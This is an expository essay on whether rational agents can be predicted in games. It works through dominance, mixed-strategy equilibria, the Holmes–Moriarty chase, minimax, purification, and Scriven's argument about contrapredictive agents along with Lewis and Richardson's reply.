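# Whether strictly rational agents are predictable in games

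## What it means for a rational agent to be predictable

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each participant gets depends on what the others do. It usually assumes that the participants are rational. In a large class of decisions, rational agents are easy to predict. Moods and mistakes, which make people hard to forecast, don't affect their choices, so anyone who can work out an agent's best option knows what the agent will do. In some games this reasoning fails, for several separate reasons.

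A strictly rational agent, in the sense used here, always chooses an option with the highest expected utility given its beliefs, however small the margin. Utility is a number the agent assigns to each possible outcome, and it is larger the more the agent prefers that outcome. To find an option's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that the option will lead to it, as the agent judges it, and adds up the results.

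An agent that cares only about money, with utility equal to dollars, always takes $20 over $19.99, whereas a person in a hurry might sometimes take the smaller sum. Offered a choice between $20 for certain and a coin toss that pays $50 on heads, the agent chooses the toss if it believes the coin is fair, because half of $50 is $25. If it believes heads has only a 30% chance, the toss is worth $15 and it takes the $20. A predictor therefore needs to know what the agent believes as well as what it wants. A predictor who knows both can forecast the choice with certainty when one option has a higher expected utility than the others.

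### Games that payoffs can settle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility for each player for every combination of actions. Game theorists call these utilities payoffs. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players, Ann and Bob, each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's.

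| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ann defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Bob defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. She gets more by defecting in both cases, so defecting strictly dominates cooperating. The same holds for Bob, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. This game is easier to predict than the coin toss because Ann's choice doesn't depend on her beliefs about Bob.

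The argument assumes that Ann takes Bob's choice to be independent of hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if Ann believes Bob will match whatever she does, she is in effect choosing between payoffs of 3 and 1, and cooperating may be rational for her.

Dominance can also settle games in which only one player starts with a dominated action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives this example, in which a player called Row picks a row and a player called Col picks a column:

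| | Col plays C1 | Col plays C2 | Col plays C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays R1** | 3, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Row plays R2** | 5, 4 | 2, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **Row plays R3** | 4, 3 | 3, 2 | 2, 4 |

R2 gives Row a higher payoff than R1 in every column, so Row will not play R1. Col's only reason to consider C2 was that it is the best reply to R1. With R1 gone, C1 gives Col a higher payoff than C2 in both remaining rows, so Col drops C2. R3 was better than R2 only in that column, so Row drops R3. Col now expects Row to play R2 and picks C1, which gives a payoff of 4, over C3, which gives 2. The forecast is R2 and C1. This procedure is called iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies.

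Each step needs more knowledge than the one before. Row can discard R1 knowing only her own payoffs. Col can discard C2 only if he knows Row's payoffs, knows that Row knows them, and knows that Row is rational. Row can discard R3 only if she knows that Col knows all this, is rational, and knows his own payoffs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in a long chain, even small uncertainties about what the others know can undermine the result. Theorists usually avoid counting the steps by assuming common knowledge of rationality, which means that everyone is rational, everyone knows that everyone is rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

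Even this assumption often leaves more than one possible outcome. A central theorem of the field is that if players are rational and commonly believe that they are, they will play only strategies that survive iterated elimination. Conversely, for every combination of surviving strategies, some beliefs would lead rational players who commonly believe each other rational to play it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a three-by-three game in which elimination leaves each player with two actions. Ann can play x or y, Bob can play l or c, and both get 3 at (x, l) or (y, c) and 1 otherwise. Suppose Ann plays x because she expects l, while Bob plays c because he expects y. Each has chosen rationally given a reasonable belief about a rational opponent, but both beliefs are wrong. An observer who knew the payoffs, and knew that rationality was common knowledge, could have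 ruled out only five of the nine original outcomes.

### Matching Pennies

A best response is an option that is optimal for a player given what it expects the others to do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. Ann's x and Bob's c in the last example are not an equilibrium, because either player would have switched if they had known the other's choice. R2 and C1 are an equilibrium, and so is mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

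The players in these examples use pure strategies, which are plans that fix one action for each situation. Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. The standard example is Matching Pennies, in which Row and Col each show one side of a coin at the same time. Row wins if the sides match, and Col wins if they differ.

| | Col shows heads | Col shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
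| **Row shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

If both players show the same side, Col would rather have shown the other, and if they show different sides, Row would rather have switched. One player therefore always has a reason to switch, and the switches eventually lead back to where they started. An analyst who tries to forecast this game by finding each player's best option never settles on an outcome, because each player's best option depends on what the other chooses.

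The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which are plans that choose among actions with stated probabilities. If each player shows heads with probability one half, each has an expected payoff of 0 and neither can do better by changing strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium when mixed strategies are allowed.

However, the existence of an equilibrium does not mean that players will reach it. The usual sufficient condition for two players to reach a pure-strategy equilibrium is that both are rational and each knows what the other will choose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this requirement implausibly strong, since players often do not know how their opponents will play. The argument also derives the equilibrium from the players' correct predictions of each other, whereas a predictor would want to derive predictions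 from the equilibrium.

### Who predicts what, and from what

People who disagree about whether rational agents are predictable often have different kinds of prediction in mind. The predictions may differ in who makes them, what they are about, what information they use, and whether the agent knows about them.

The predictor may be an opponent, an outside observer or a designer. An opponent acts on its forecast, which changes the value of the agent's options. For example, if Col can tell that Row will show heads, then heads is a losing choice for Row. An observer who writes a forecast in a sealed envelope does not affect the game. A designer may have chosen the agent's goals, and so may know things that the other two do not. The agent may also need to predict itself. In one defence of Nash equilibrium, each player works out the opponent's choice by imagining itself in the opponent's position,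 and so must work out what the opponent would expect it to do. The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that an agent cannot deliberate about a choice and predict it at the same time, because a settled prediction would leave nothing to deliberate about. His objection applies to an agent that is still deciding, and does not rule out somebody else predicting the same choice.

A predictor can try to forecast an agent's action, the probability of that action, or only the result. In Matching Pennies at equilibrium, an observer cannot guess Row's next move with better than even odds, but can say exactly how likely heads is and that Row's average winnings over many rounds will be close to zero. Two people could therefore disagree about whether Row is predictable and both be right, because they have different kinds of forecast in mind.

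Whether an agent is predictable also depends on what the predictor knows. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a predictor can work out what the players will do from the payoffs if it knows that they are rational and choose independently. In other cases, the predictor may not know the payoffs and may have to rely on a record of past play. If the agent is a computer program, the predictor may be able to read its code or run a copy. A proof that an agent can't be predicted from past play doesn't rule out predicting it from its code.

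Finally, an agent may not know about the prediction, may know only that one exists, or may know what it is. Newcomb's problem, a well-known thought experiment, illustrates the second case. A predictor with a very good record offers an agent two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take both. The agent knows that the predictor has already made a forecast but does not know what it is, and the predictor can go on being right. By contrast, if Row learned in time that Col expected heads and was about to show tails, Row would show tails, making Col's prediction wrong.

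### Two strengths of the claim

The claim that rational agents are unpredictable has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, some choices of some rational agents cannot be predicted, at least by certain predictors with certain information. Foster and Young (2001) defend a precise claim of this type in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*. They describe games in which perfectly rational players who are uncertain about their opponents' payoffs cannot learn to predict those opponents, even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. Their stated conclusion covers prediction based only on the actions that players observe.

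The stronger version is that strict rationality itself makes an agent harder to predict than a less strict agent would be in its place. This doesn't follow from the weaker version, since the less strict agent might be at least as hard to predict in the same games.

Matching Pennies shows how the stronger version could be true. Suppose Row believes that Col will show heads with probability q. Row's expected payoff is then 2q − 1 from showing heads and 1 − 2q from showing tails. If q is 0.51, heads is worth 0.02 and tails −0.02, so a strictly rational Row shows heads with certainty. If q is 0.49, Row shows tails with certainty. An observer who knows Row's belief only to within a few percentage points cannot tell which side Row will show, and a forecast that puts all its weight on one side may be completely wrong. A player who follows a smoothed best response favours better options but gives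 slightly worse ones some probability. If those probabilities change gradually enough with the payoffs, this player shows heads about half the time whether q is 0.49 or 0.51. The observer can then forecast the probability of heads closely, but still can't tell which side the player will show.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the strictly rational player's action is easier to predict. That player defects every time, while the smoothed player sometimes cooperates, and nobody can say in advance when. Whether strict rationality makes a player easier to predict therefore depends on the game and on whether the predictor wants to know the action or its probability.

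### Rescher's exceptions

Nicholas Rescher (1995), in *Predictive incapacity and rational decision*, holds that even agents with free will must be substantially predictable if they are rational. He allows exceptions when an agent has too little information for its reasons to determine a choice, and when equally cogent analyses of the same situation recommend different choices. He counts the Prisoner's Dilemma as an exception of the second kind, which is hard to reconcile with the dominance argument unless one also takes seriously the idea that the two players' choices might be correlated.

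The first exception occurs when two options have exactly the same expected utility. A strictly rational agent can take either one, so a predictor cannot tell which it will take just from knowing that it is rational.

The second depends on whether the competing analyses really are equally good, and Rescher's main example is open to challenge. Dr. Psycho has given you an apple that he may have poisoned, and you have eaten it. He now offers you a pill that is fatal by itself but works as an antidote to the poison, with minor side effects. He poisoned the apple if and only if he predicted that you would take the pill, so you live if he predicted correctly and die if he did not. *The Dr. Psycho Paradox and Newcomb's Problem* (Clark and Shackel, 2006) sets out the two calculations that Rescher gave in a later book. Life counts as 1, death as −1, and life with side effects as slightly less than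 1.

One calculation uses the probability p that the doctor predicted correctly. Taking the pill is then worth slightly less than 2p − 1, and refusing it is worth exactly 2p − 1, so you should refuse. The other uses the probability q that the apple is poisoned. Taking the pill is then worth slightly less than 2q − 1, and refusing it is worth 1 − 2q, so you should take it if the apple is clearly more likely than not to be poisoned. Rescher found no reason to prefer either calculation and concluded that the probabilities might not be well defined.

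Clark and Shackel reply that the calculations rest on three premises that cannot all be true. The first two are that the doctor is equally likely to be right, and the apple equally likely to be poisoned, whether or not you take the pill. The third is Rescher's stipulation that q is higher than one half. If you take the pill, the doctor is right exactly when the apple is poisoned, which has probability q. If you refuse, he is right exactly when it is clean, which has probability 1 − q. The first two premises can therefore both hold only if q is one half, which contradicts the third. Any two of the premises are consistent, but an agent with coherent beliefs has to give up one of them.

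This reply seems right, and it considerably narrows Rescher's second exception, but some disagreement remains between evidential and causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act using the probabilities of outcomes given that the agent performs it. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about, and since the apple is already eaten, it recommends the pill whenever poison is more likely than not. The two theories can recommend different choices, most famously in Newcomb's problem, where Clark and Shackel follow the causal theory and take both boxes. But a predictor who knows which theory the agent follows and what probabilities it assigns can still work out the choice unless the options tie.

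Dr. Psycho's patient also differs from Row in that the patient would fulfill a prediction after learning it. A patient who learns that the doctor predicted "take" knows that the apple is poisoned and takes the pill, while one who learns that he predicted "refuse" knows that the apple is clean and refuses. In Matching Pennies, if Row learned of a prediction that Col had acted on, Row would do the opposite.

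## Outguessing an opponent and choosing at random

The economist Oskar Morgenstern used a chase from a Sherlock Holmes story to show why rational opponents can have trouble predicting each other. He told it in a 1928 book on economic forecasting and returned to it in a 1935 essay on perfect foresight. Holmes boards a train from London to Dover, where he can take a boat to the Continent. As the train leaves, he sees his enemy Professor Moriarty on the platform. Moriarty has seen him too, and can hire a special train to overtake him. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. Each man must decide where to get off without knowing the other's choice, and if both get off at the same station, Moriarty will kill Holmes.

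Holmes wants to reach Dover. If Moriarty expects him to go there, Moriarty will go to Dover too, so Holmes should get off at Canterbury. If Moriarty expects that, he will stop at Canterbury, so Holmes should stay on to Dover. Each further round of "he thinks that I think" reverses the conclusion. If Holmes knew that Moriarty always stopped reasoning after a certain number of rounds, he could go one round further and be safe, but in the story he has no way to know where Moriarty will stop. Morgenstern concluded in 1935 that only an arbitrary decision, not any amount of knowledge, could end the chain.

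A better theory of rational choice would not help if it had to prescribe one station for each man. If both men knew the theory and it prescribed the same station, Holmes would do better to ignore it. If it prescribed different stations, Moriarty would do better to ignore it. A theory that both men know and have reason to follow can instead give each man a probability of choosing each station.

### Holmes and Moriarty as a game

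Morgenstern later worked with the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, extended a theory that von Neumann had first published in 1928, and they used the chase as an example. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, quotes their account and gives the payoffs they assigned to Moriarty:

| | Holmes gets off at Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
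|---|---|---|
| **Moriarty gets off at Dover** | 100 | 0 |
| **Moriarty gets off at Canterbury** | −50 | 100 |

Moriarty gets 100 if he catches Holmes at either station, 0 if Holmes escapes at Canterbury, since Holmes is then alive but still in England, and −50 if Holmes reaches the Continent. Holmes's payoffs are the same numbers with the signs reversed, which makes this a zero-sum game. The exact values are a matter of judgement, as Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* points out, but once they are fixed, the rest can be calculated.

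Suppose Moriarty goes to Dover with probability p. If Holmes also goes to Dover, Moriarty's expected payoff is 100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury, it is 100(1 − p). The first amount rises with p and the second falls. If Holmes knew p, he would choose the station that left Moriarty with less, so Moriarty does best by making the two amounts equal. Both are 40 when p is 0.6. At p = 0.5, Holmes could limit him to 25 by going to Dover, and at p = 0.7, Holmes could limit him to 30 by getting off at Canterbury.

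The same reasoning gives Holmes's mix. If he gets off at Canterbury with probability c, Moriarty expects 100(1 − c) from going to Dover and 150c − 50 from stopping at Canterbury. Both are again 40 when c is 0.6. So Moriarty should go to Dover with probability 0.6, and Holmes should get off at Canterbury with the same probability.

The two men meet at Dover with probability 0.6 × 0.4 and at Canterbury with probability 0.4 × 0.6, so Holmes dies with probability 0.48. He reaches the Continent with probability 0.16, and with probability 0.36 he gets off safely at Canterbury but does not escape completely.

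### The minimax theorem

Randomising protects each man from an opponent who discovers his plan. If Moriarty had to settle on one station and Holmes found out which, the most Moriarty could guarantee himself would be 0, by going to Dover. If Holmes had to settle on one station and Moriarty found out, Moriarty would get 100. When both can randomise, this gap between 0 and 100 closes. Moriarty can guarantee himself an average of 40, and Holmes can keep that average from exceeding 40.

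Von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to every zero-sum game with two players and a finite number of options. Each such game has a number called its value. One player has a strategy that guarantees an average payoff of at least this value, and the opponent has a strategy that is guaranteed to limit that average payoff to at most the value. In some games pure strategies are enough, but in others, like this one, the players have to mix.

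The French mathematician Émile Borel had written about such games before 1928, and in 1953 his compatriot Maurice Fréchet proposed recognising him as the founder of game theory. According to Carter, von Neumann replied that the claim had no merit because Borel had been unable to prove the theorem.

Neither man needs to keep his probabilities secret. Holmes could announce that he will roll a ten-sided die and get off at Canterbury on any number from one to six, and Moriarty still could not average more than 40. Holmes only has to hide the result of the roll. Correctly forecasting his action would raise Moriarty's average by 60 points, from 40 to 100, while knowing his probabilities would not raise it at all.

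### Forecasting the odds

As in Matching Pennies, an observer who expects equilibrium play can work out both players' mixes from the payoffs. In larger games the calculation is longer but still routine. The website Theorem of the Day solves one zero-sum game by turning it into a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Some games have several optimal mixes, so an observer cannot tell from the payoffs alone which one a player will use. But they all give the same value, so the average result can be easier to forecast than the probabilities behind it.

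The observer's best guess is that Holmes will choose Canterbury, which will be wrong four times in ten. Moriarty's most likely choice is Dover, so an observer who treated both guesses as certain would forecast that Holmes escapes at Canterbury. That forecast has only a 36% chance of being right, and it leaves out the 48% chance that Holmes dies.

Arthur Conan Doyle ended the episode this way, with Holmes at Canterbury watching Moriarty's special train go by. Von Neumann and Morgenstern noted in a footnote that Doyle had given each man his most probable course, replacing a 60% probability with certainty. They found the result misleading, since the odds favoured Moriarty and Holmes was "as good as 48% dead" when his train left London. They also cited Morgenstern's 1928 suggestion that the trip was unnecessary because the loser could be determined before it started.

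Carter objects that this confuses the odds before the journey with its result. Holmes will either live or die, and he would be well advised to insist on playing the game out. Carter is right that Conan Doyle's ending is consistent with the theory, since all four combinations of stations can occur. But the footnote is also right that each player's most likely action can be a poor guide to the joint outcome.

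### Why a player's own payoffs are not enough

Each man's mix in the last calculation made the other man's two options equally good. This is the indifference condition. A player who mixes between two actions in equilibrium must expect the same payoff from both, because otherwise the player would take the better one. The opponent's probabilities make the two payoffs equal, so each player's mix depends on the opponent's payoffs.

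In a mixed-strategy equilibrium, each player's probabilities depend only on the other player's payoffs. This is hard to see in a zero-sum game, because one player's payoffs determine the other's. Rasmusen (2005) works through a game that is not zero-sum, in which a government decides whether to aid a pauper and the pauper decides whether to work. If the government gives aid with probability a, the pauper expects 3a from loafing and 1 + a from working. These are equal when a is one half, so the government gives aid half the time, a figure that comes entirely from the pauper's payoffs. The pauper works with probability 0.2, which leaves the government indifferent.

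Under this condition, Holmes becomes less likely to reach the Continent if he values it more. Suppose reaching it becomes worth 150 to him instead of 50, while Moriarty's payoffs stay the same. In equilibrium, Holmes still goes to Dover with probability 0.4, because that keeps Moriarty indifferent, but Moriarty goes there more often. If Moriarty goes to Dover with probability p, Holmes now expects 150 − 250p from Dover and 100p − 100 from Canterbury, which are equal when p is 5/7, or about 0.71. Holmes's chance of reaching the Continent therefore falls from 16% to about 11%.

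If the two men are in equilibrium, a predictor can therefore use Moriarty's preferences to calculate how likely Holmes is to get off at Canterbury, but can't do so from Holmes's preferences alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, each player's own payoffs determined that player's choice.

### Why randomise at all?

The indifference condition also raises a difficulty for the whole solution, because it leaves a player with no reason to prefer the mix that the theory assigns. The expected payoff of a mix is a weighted average of the expected payoffs of the actions in it, so it cannot be higher than the best of them. If Holmes is certain that Moriarty will go to Dover with probability 0.6, he expects to lose 40 whether he gets off at Canterbury, stays on to Dover, or tosses a coin of any bias to decide.

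A player who rolls a die to choose his action has no reason to obey the result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this point to R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who wrote an early textbook on game theory. Even if two players had agreed beforehand on the probabilities to use, a player whose die picked one action might as well take another.

This casts doubt on the claim that an observer can at least forecast the probabilities. Holmes could be rational, hold a correct belief about Moriarty, and still get off at Canterbury always, never or with any probability in between. If he gets off there with probability 0.6, something else must explain it. Game theorists have offered several explanations, with different consequences for anyone trying to predict him.

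#### Protection against being read

The calculation above took Moriarty's probabilities as given. Suppose instead that Holmes fears Moriarty can foresee and respond to everything about his plan except how the die will land. If Holmes plans to get off at a particular station, he loses 100. If he plans to toss a fair coin, Moriarty's best response is to go to Dover, and Holmes loses 50 on average. If he plans to get off at Canterbury with probability 0.6, he loses 40 on average, and he loses more with any other plan. Against such an opponent, a strictly rational Holmes has a positive reason to randomise with exactly these odds.

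This also partly answers Luce and Raiffa. If Holmes tends to give in to the temptation to get off at Canterbury after the die has told him to stay on, his real probability of getting off there is higher than 0.6, and an opponent who understands him well enough will take advantage of it.

On this account, Holmes randomizes deliberately. Someone who knew his mind perfectly could predict his probabilities but not his action, unless they could see the die or predict how it would fall. Holmes needs a real source of randomness, because a person who tries to choose "at random" in his head may fall into a pattern.

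The account also depends on Holmes's fear that Moriarty can predict his choice. If Holmes thinks Moriarty has chosen independently and is 70% likely to go to Dover, his expected loss from getting off at Canterbury is 30, which is better than the 40 that his mix guarantees. A strictly rational Holmes would then get off at Canterbury for certain. A player who still mixes, to be safe in the worst case, is following a different rule from maximising expected utility.

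#### Small private differences in payoffs

In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi explained mixed equilibria without assuming that players deliberately randomize. A payoff table only approximates what people want, and their preferences vary slightly from day to day for reasons that others cannot see. Harsanyi added small random fluctuations of this kind to the payoffs, with each player knowing his own but not the other's. He showed that, as the fluctuations shrink to zero, almost any mixed equilibrium of the original game is the limit of equilibria in which everyone uses a pure strategy. Theorists call this result purification.

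In the chase, for example, suppose Holmes has a private liking or dislike for getting off at Canterbury, worth anything from −5 to 5 points, with all values equally likely. Moriarty has a private liking or dislike for going to Dover, drawn from the same range in the same way. In equilibrium, Holmes gets off at Canterbury unless he dislikes it by more than about 0.96 points, and Moriarty goes to Dover unless he dislikes it by more than about 1.04.

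Each man then takes the option that is better for him on the day, and the two options are almost never equally good. Moriarty cannot see Holmes's private preference, so he should expect Holmes to get off at Canterbury with probability 0.596. Holmes, likewise, should expect Moriarty to go to Dover with probability 0.604. If the private preferences are worth at most 1 point either way, the probabilities are 0.599 and 0.601. Both approach the original 0.6 as the preferences shrink, even though neither man is trying to produce those odds.

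Here the unpredictability comes from missing information. An opponent who knows only the general range of Holmes's preferences can forecast the probability of each action. A designer who could read his exact preference and his belief about Moriarty could forecast the action itself. The 60–40 mixture therefore reflects what most predictors don't know about Holmes, who is not himself uncertain about what he will do.

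Purification explains why players would keep to an equilibrium once they were in it, but not how they would get there, and it requires very precise beliefs. In the version with preferences of up to 5 points, Holmes gets off at Canterbury whatever his private preference if he thinks Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.62, and always stays on to Dover if he thinks the probability is 0.58. An error of two percentage points is therefore enough to make a 60% forecast of Holmes's move badly wrong, and the smaller the private preferences are, the smaller the error needs to be. The same sensitivity made the strictly rational player in Matching Pennies jump from heads to tails.

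#### Mixing as the opponent's uncertainty

A third explanation gives up the idea that Holmes's choice is random. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001) offers two readings of the concept. In one, probabilistic rules govern what the players do. In the other, the players are unsure about each other. On the second reading, the statement that Holmes gets off at Canterbury with probability 0.6 describes Moriarty's uncertainty about Holmes, who may have made a firm decision hours earlier.

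The 0.6 figure is then a condition on what the two men can believe about each other. For a two-player game, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives sufficient conditions for this: each player knows the game, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other believes. Suppose Moriarty thought Holmes more than 60% likely to get off at Canterbury. His only best response would be to go there too. Holmes, knowing Moriarty's belief and that he is rational, would be certain that Moriarty was going to Canterbury, so he could not also think him 60% likely to be at Dover. Their beliefs are consistent under these conditions only if each man is indifferent between Canterbury and Dover.

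On this reading, Holmes doesn't roll a die, so there is no puzzle about why he should. But an observer can also infer much less about his behavior from the equilibrium. It no longer implies that Holmes would get off at Canterbury in 60% of such chases, so a record showing that he always did would not contradict it. A friend who knows that Holmes hates boats could forecast his choice with confidence, while Moriarty, who doesn't know this, remains rationally uncertain. The observer can still calculate from the payoffs how unsure Moriarty must be.

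The beliefs in this equilibrium are hard to maintain if the two men meet often. If Holmes got off at Canterbury every week and Moriarty could see the record, Moriarty would have good reason to raise his estimate above 60%, and would then go to Canterbury and catch him.

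## Agents that work out a prediction and defeat it

Rolling a die limits Holmes's average loss to 40, but he could do better if he knew where Moriarty expected him to get off. If Moriarty expected him at Dover and went there, Holmes could get off at Canterbury and lose nothing. If Moriarty expected him at Canterbury, Holmes could stay on to Dover and gain 50. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven considered an agent that can always defeat a prediction this way because it can work out what the predictor will conclude. He argued that the predictor then cannot infer the agent's choice, however much it knows about the agent.

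Scriven started from public forecasts that defeat themselves and noticed that a forecast can do this without being published. If an insurance agent turns down a driver's application for collision cover, the driver can tell that the insurance agent expects another accident, and may drive more carefully and prove him wrong. A driver who knew everything the insurance agent knew could reach the same conclusion without any hint.

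An agent that wants to avoid being predicted does better by working out the prediction and choosing something else than by choosing at random. A random choice among n options matches the prediction one time in n, so always avoiding the prediction gains the agent, on average, an extra 1/n of the value it places on surprise. This is half that value with two options and a hundredth with a hundred.

### Scriven's proof

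A predictor, P, tries to infer from a body of information which of two or more options an agent, C, will choose. Scriven assumes that P is rational and intelligent, and sets three conditions on C:

1. C chooses rationally, so as to maximise its expected utility, and is able to take any of the options.
2. C is contrapredictive, which means that it gains more from falsifying a prediction than from any difference between its options. In symbols, u > max ūᵢ − min ūᵢ, where ūᵢ is the utility of option i if P has predicted it, and u is the extra utility of choosing an option that P has not predicted.
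3. C knows what P's information is, and can work out what it implies about C's choice before the time comes to choose.

Suppose C has two options, worth 10 and 7 if P predicts them, and C gets an extra 5 for choosing the one P didn't predict. If P predicts the better option, C switches to the other and gets 12. If surprising P added only 2, switching would give C 9, so a strictly rational C would take the better option even though P had predicted it. Anyone who knew these utilities could then predict C's choice with certainty.

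The proof is by contradiction. Assume that P's information implies that C will choose option A, and that this prediction is true. P is rational, so P predicts A. C has the same information and enough time, so C knows that P predicts A. C gains by choosing something else and, being rational, does so. This contradicts the assumption that C will choose A. Any prediction that P's information implies is therefore false. True information cannot imply anything false, so if all of P's information about C is true, it implies no prediction.

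Randomness plays no part in this. Scriven pointed out that C could be a computer following fixed rules, and that somebody could give an exact explanation of its choice afterwards. He concluded that a deterministic system need not be predictable.

Scriven used an experiment on himself to answer the objection that C would have to do whatever an all-knowing predictor had foreseen. Somebody guesses at random whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and he turns the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have announced, so after ten rounds the chance that none matched is 1 in 1,024. He can therefore be almost sure that hearing the all-knowing prediction would not have stopped him from turning the other way.

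The proof does not establish what C will do. If P cannot reach a prediction, every option counts as unpredicted, and C seems to have a good reason to take the one it values most. But if P could infer that C would reason this way, C would have a reason to avoid that option, which is the same regress that Morgenstern found in the chase. Scriven answered that C may well take its favourite option, but that P can never have reliable grounds for expecting it to.

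### What the agent must be able to do

The proof depends on C's ability to reason. Suppose C wants just as much to surprise P but cannot work out what P's information implies, so it knows that P has made a prediction but not which one. If C chooses by habit, P may know the habit and predict C correctly every time. If C tries to do something unusual, P may know what C tends to do in that case. C can still protect itself by tossing a coin, but it cannot reliably defeat P without one. In this situation, a more capable agent is harder to predict than a less capable one with the same goals, which is the stronger version of the claim about rational agents.

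However, this applies only to predictions that the agent has to infer. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács describes a machine with a red bulb and a blue bulb, one of which will light at noon. A minute before noon, a superintelligent computer must predict which one by pressing a red or a blue button. A simple circuit detects which button was pressed and lights the bulb that the computer did not predict. Even if the computer knows how the circuit works, it cannot press the right button. The circuit does not reason, so an agent needs intelligence to defeat a prediction only when the prediction is hidden from it.

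Rationality also gives C a reason to act on what it has worked out. An agent that follows a smoothed best response might work out that P predicts the option worth 10 and that the other is worth 12, and still sometimes take the option worth 10.

### Objections to the proof

P might try to keep the prediction secret. Scriven replied that C does not need to see it, since C can reconstruct it from the information that P used. This is right if C knows what P knows, but P may succeed by using a fact that C doesn't know P has. For example, suppose C knows that P has seen the results of a personality test, works out that the results suggest "left", and decides to go right. If P has also learned that C saw the results and means to defy them, P can predict "right". Scriven accepted this exception, and advised a predictor with such an advantage to save it for when the stakes are high, because using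 it may reveal it. His reply therefore holds under his conditions, but they exclude a common way of predicting people, which is to use information they don't know the predictor has.

The proof also seems to let a third person predict easily that C will do the opposite of whatever P predicts. Scriven replied that "C will not choose A" gives very little information when there are many options, and that C might want to defeat the third person too. If each predictor names one of n options, C can falsify at most n − 1 different predictions. Scriven's replies fail if there are only two options and C doesn't know or care about the third person. If P says "left", anyone else who knows C's motive and what P said can be sure that C will go right. Scriven also argued that P would say nothing, because if P knew C's motive, P would see that the available information supported no prediction. The third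 person would then have nothing to reverse, but a third person with more information than P might still be able to predict C's choice.

A third objection is that P can forecast how often C will choose each option instead of forecasting a particular choice. Scriven thought C could defeat this just as easily. If P concludes that C will choose from half of the options 70% of the time, C can choose from that half 30% of the time. Reversing the percentages doesn't work when the forecast is 50%, but C could pick some other percentage. A greater difficulty is that C needs a reason to falsify the forecast. Holmes could announce his odds without losing anything, because Moriarty could not use them to catch him more often. An agent that only wants to hide its next move likewise has no reason to falsify a correct forecast of its odds. The proof therefore rules out such forecasts only if the agent also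 wants to falsify them and makes enough choices for its record to contradict them.

P might also guess correctly. Scriven replied that a guess is not a rational prediction, because P has no reason for confidence in it. That is a fair reply about lucky guesses, but some people's hunches are reliable. An experienced clinician may foresee what patients will do without being able to say how. Scriven counted this as prediction from information, by a rule that the clinician has learned but cannot state. C may know that the clinician is usually right but be unable to reproduce the hunch. C would then have to ask somebody with the same skill for a prediction, or else choose at random. Scriven conceded that such a predictor can succeed as long as the method remains a mystery.

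### Can both finish calculating?

Patrick Suppes commented on Scriven's argument before Scriven had published it. Suppes read his remarks in May 1963 at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in Columbus, Ohio, and *Philosophy of Science* printed them in 1964 as *On an Example of Unpredictability in Human Behavior*.

Lewis and Richardson challenged the proof itself in their 1966 reply, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. They agreed that a prediction fails if the agent copies the predictor's calculation and does the opposite. They added that the predictor cannot prevent this by anticipating the reversal and switching its answer, even many times, because the agent copies whichever prediction comes last.

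Lewis and Richardson objected that Scriven's argument works only if the predictor and the agent can both finish their calculations in the same contest. The predictor's failure is interesting only if it had everything it could need, including enough time and computing power. Otherwise, the failure shows only that this predictor was too slow. The agent also needs enough time and computing power to learn the prediction before it acts. Lewis and Richardson called this assumption the Compatibility Premise and said that Scriven had relied on it without noticing.

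An example with two computers of different speeds shows why the premise is doubtful. Computer C must point left or right after one minute, and computer P must record a prediction before then. P runs a copy of C's program to predict C's choice. C runs a copy of P's program and points the opposite way from P's prediction, or points left if it has not finished when the minute is up.

Suppose P can carry out 600 million steps in the minute and C only 60 million. P can simulate everything C does, even if it needs several steps to copy each of C's. P's calculation contains a copy of every step C takes, so it is too long for C to finish. C runs out of time and points left, which P has already correctly predicted from its simulation.

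If C has 600 million steps and P has 60 million, C can copy all of P's work, including the prediction P records at the end, and point the other way. P runs out of steps long before it reaches the end of C's calculation, so it has to guess. If P guesses by a fixed rule, C can copy the guess too and make it wrong.

If P and C run at the same speed, neither finishes, because each would have to do everything the other does and then something more. P could use a shortcut instead of copying C step by step, but the shortcut will give the wrong answer if C has time to copy it.

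Lewis and Richardson said that an ambiguity in ordinary language hid the premise. For any agent, some possible predictor could do enough calculation to finish, and for any predictor, some possible agent could. People might sum this up as "both can do enough to finish", but those words can also mean that both can finish when they face each other, which does not follow. Scriven's argument establishes that every predictor has some agent it cannot predict, but his thesis was that some agent exists that no predictor can predict.

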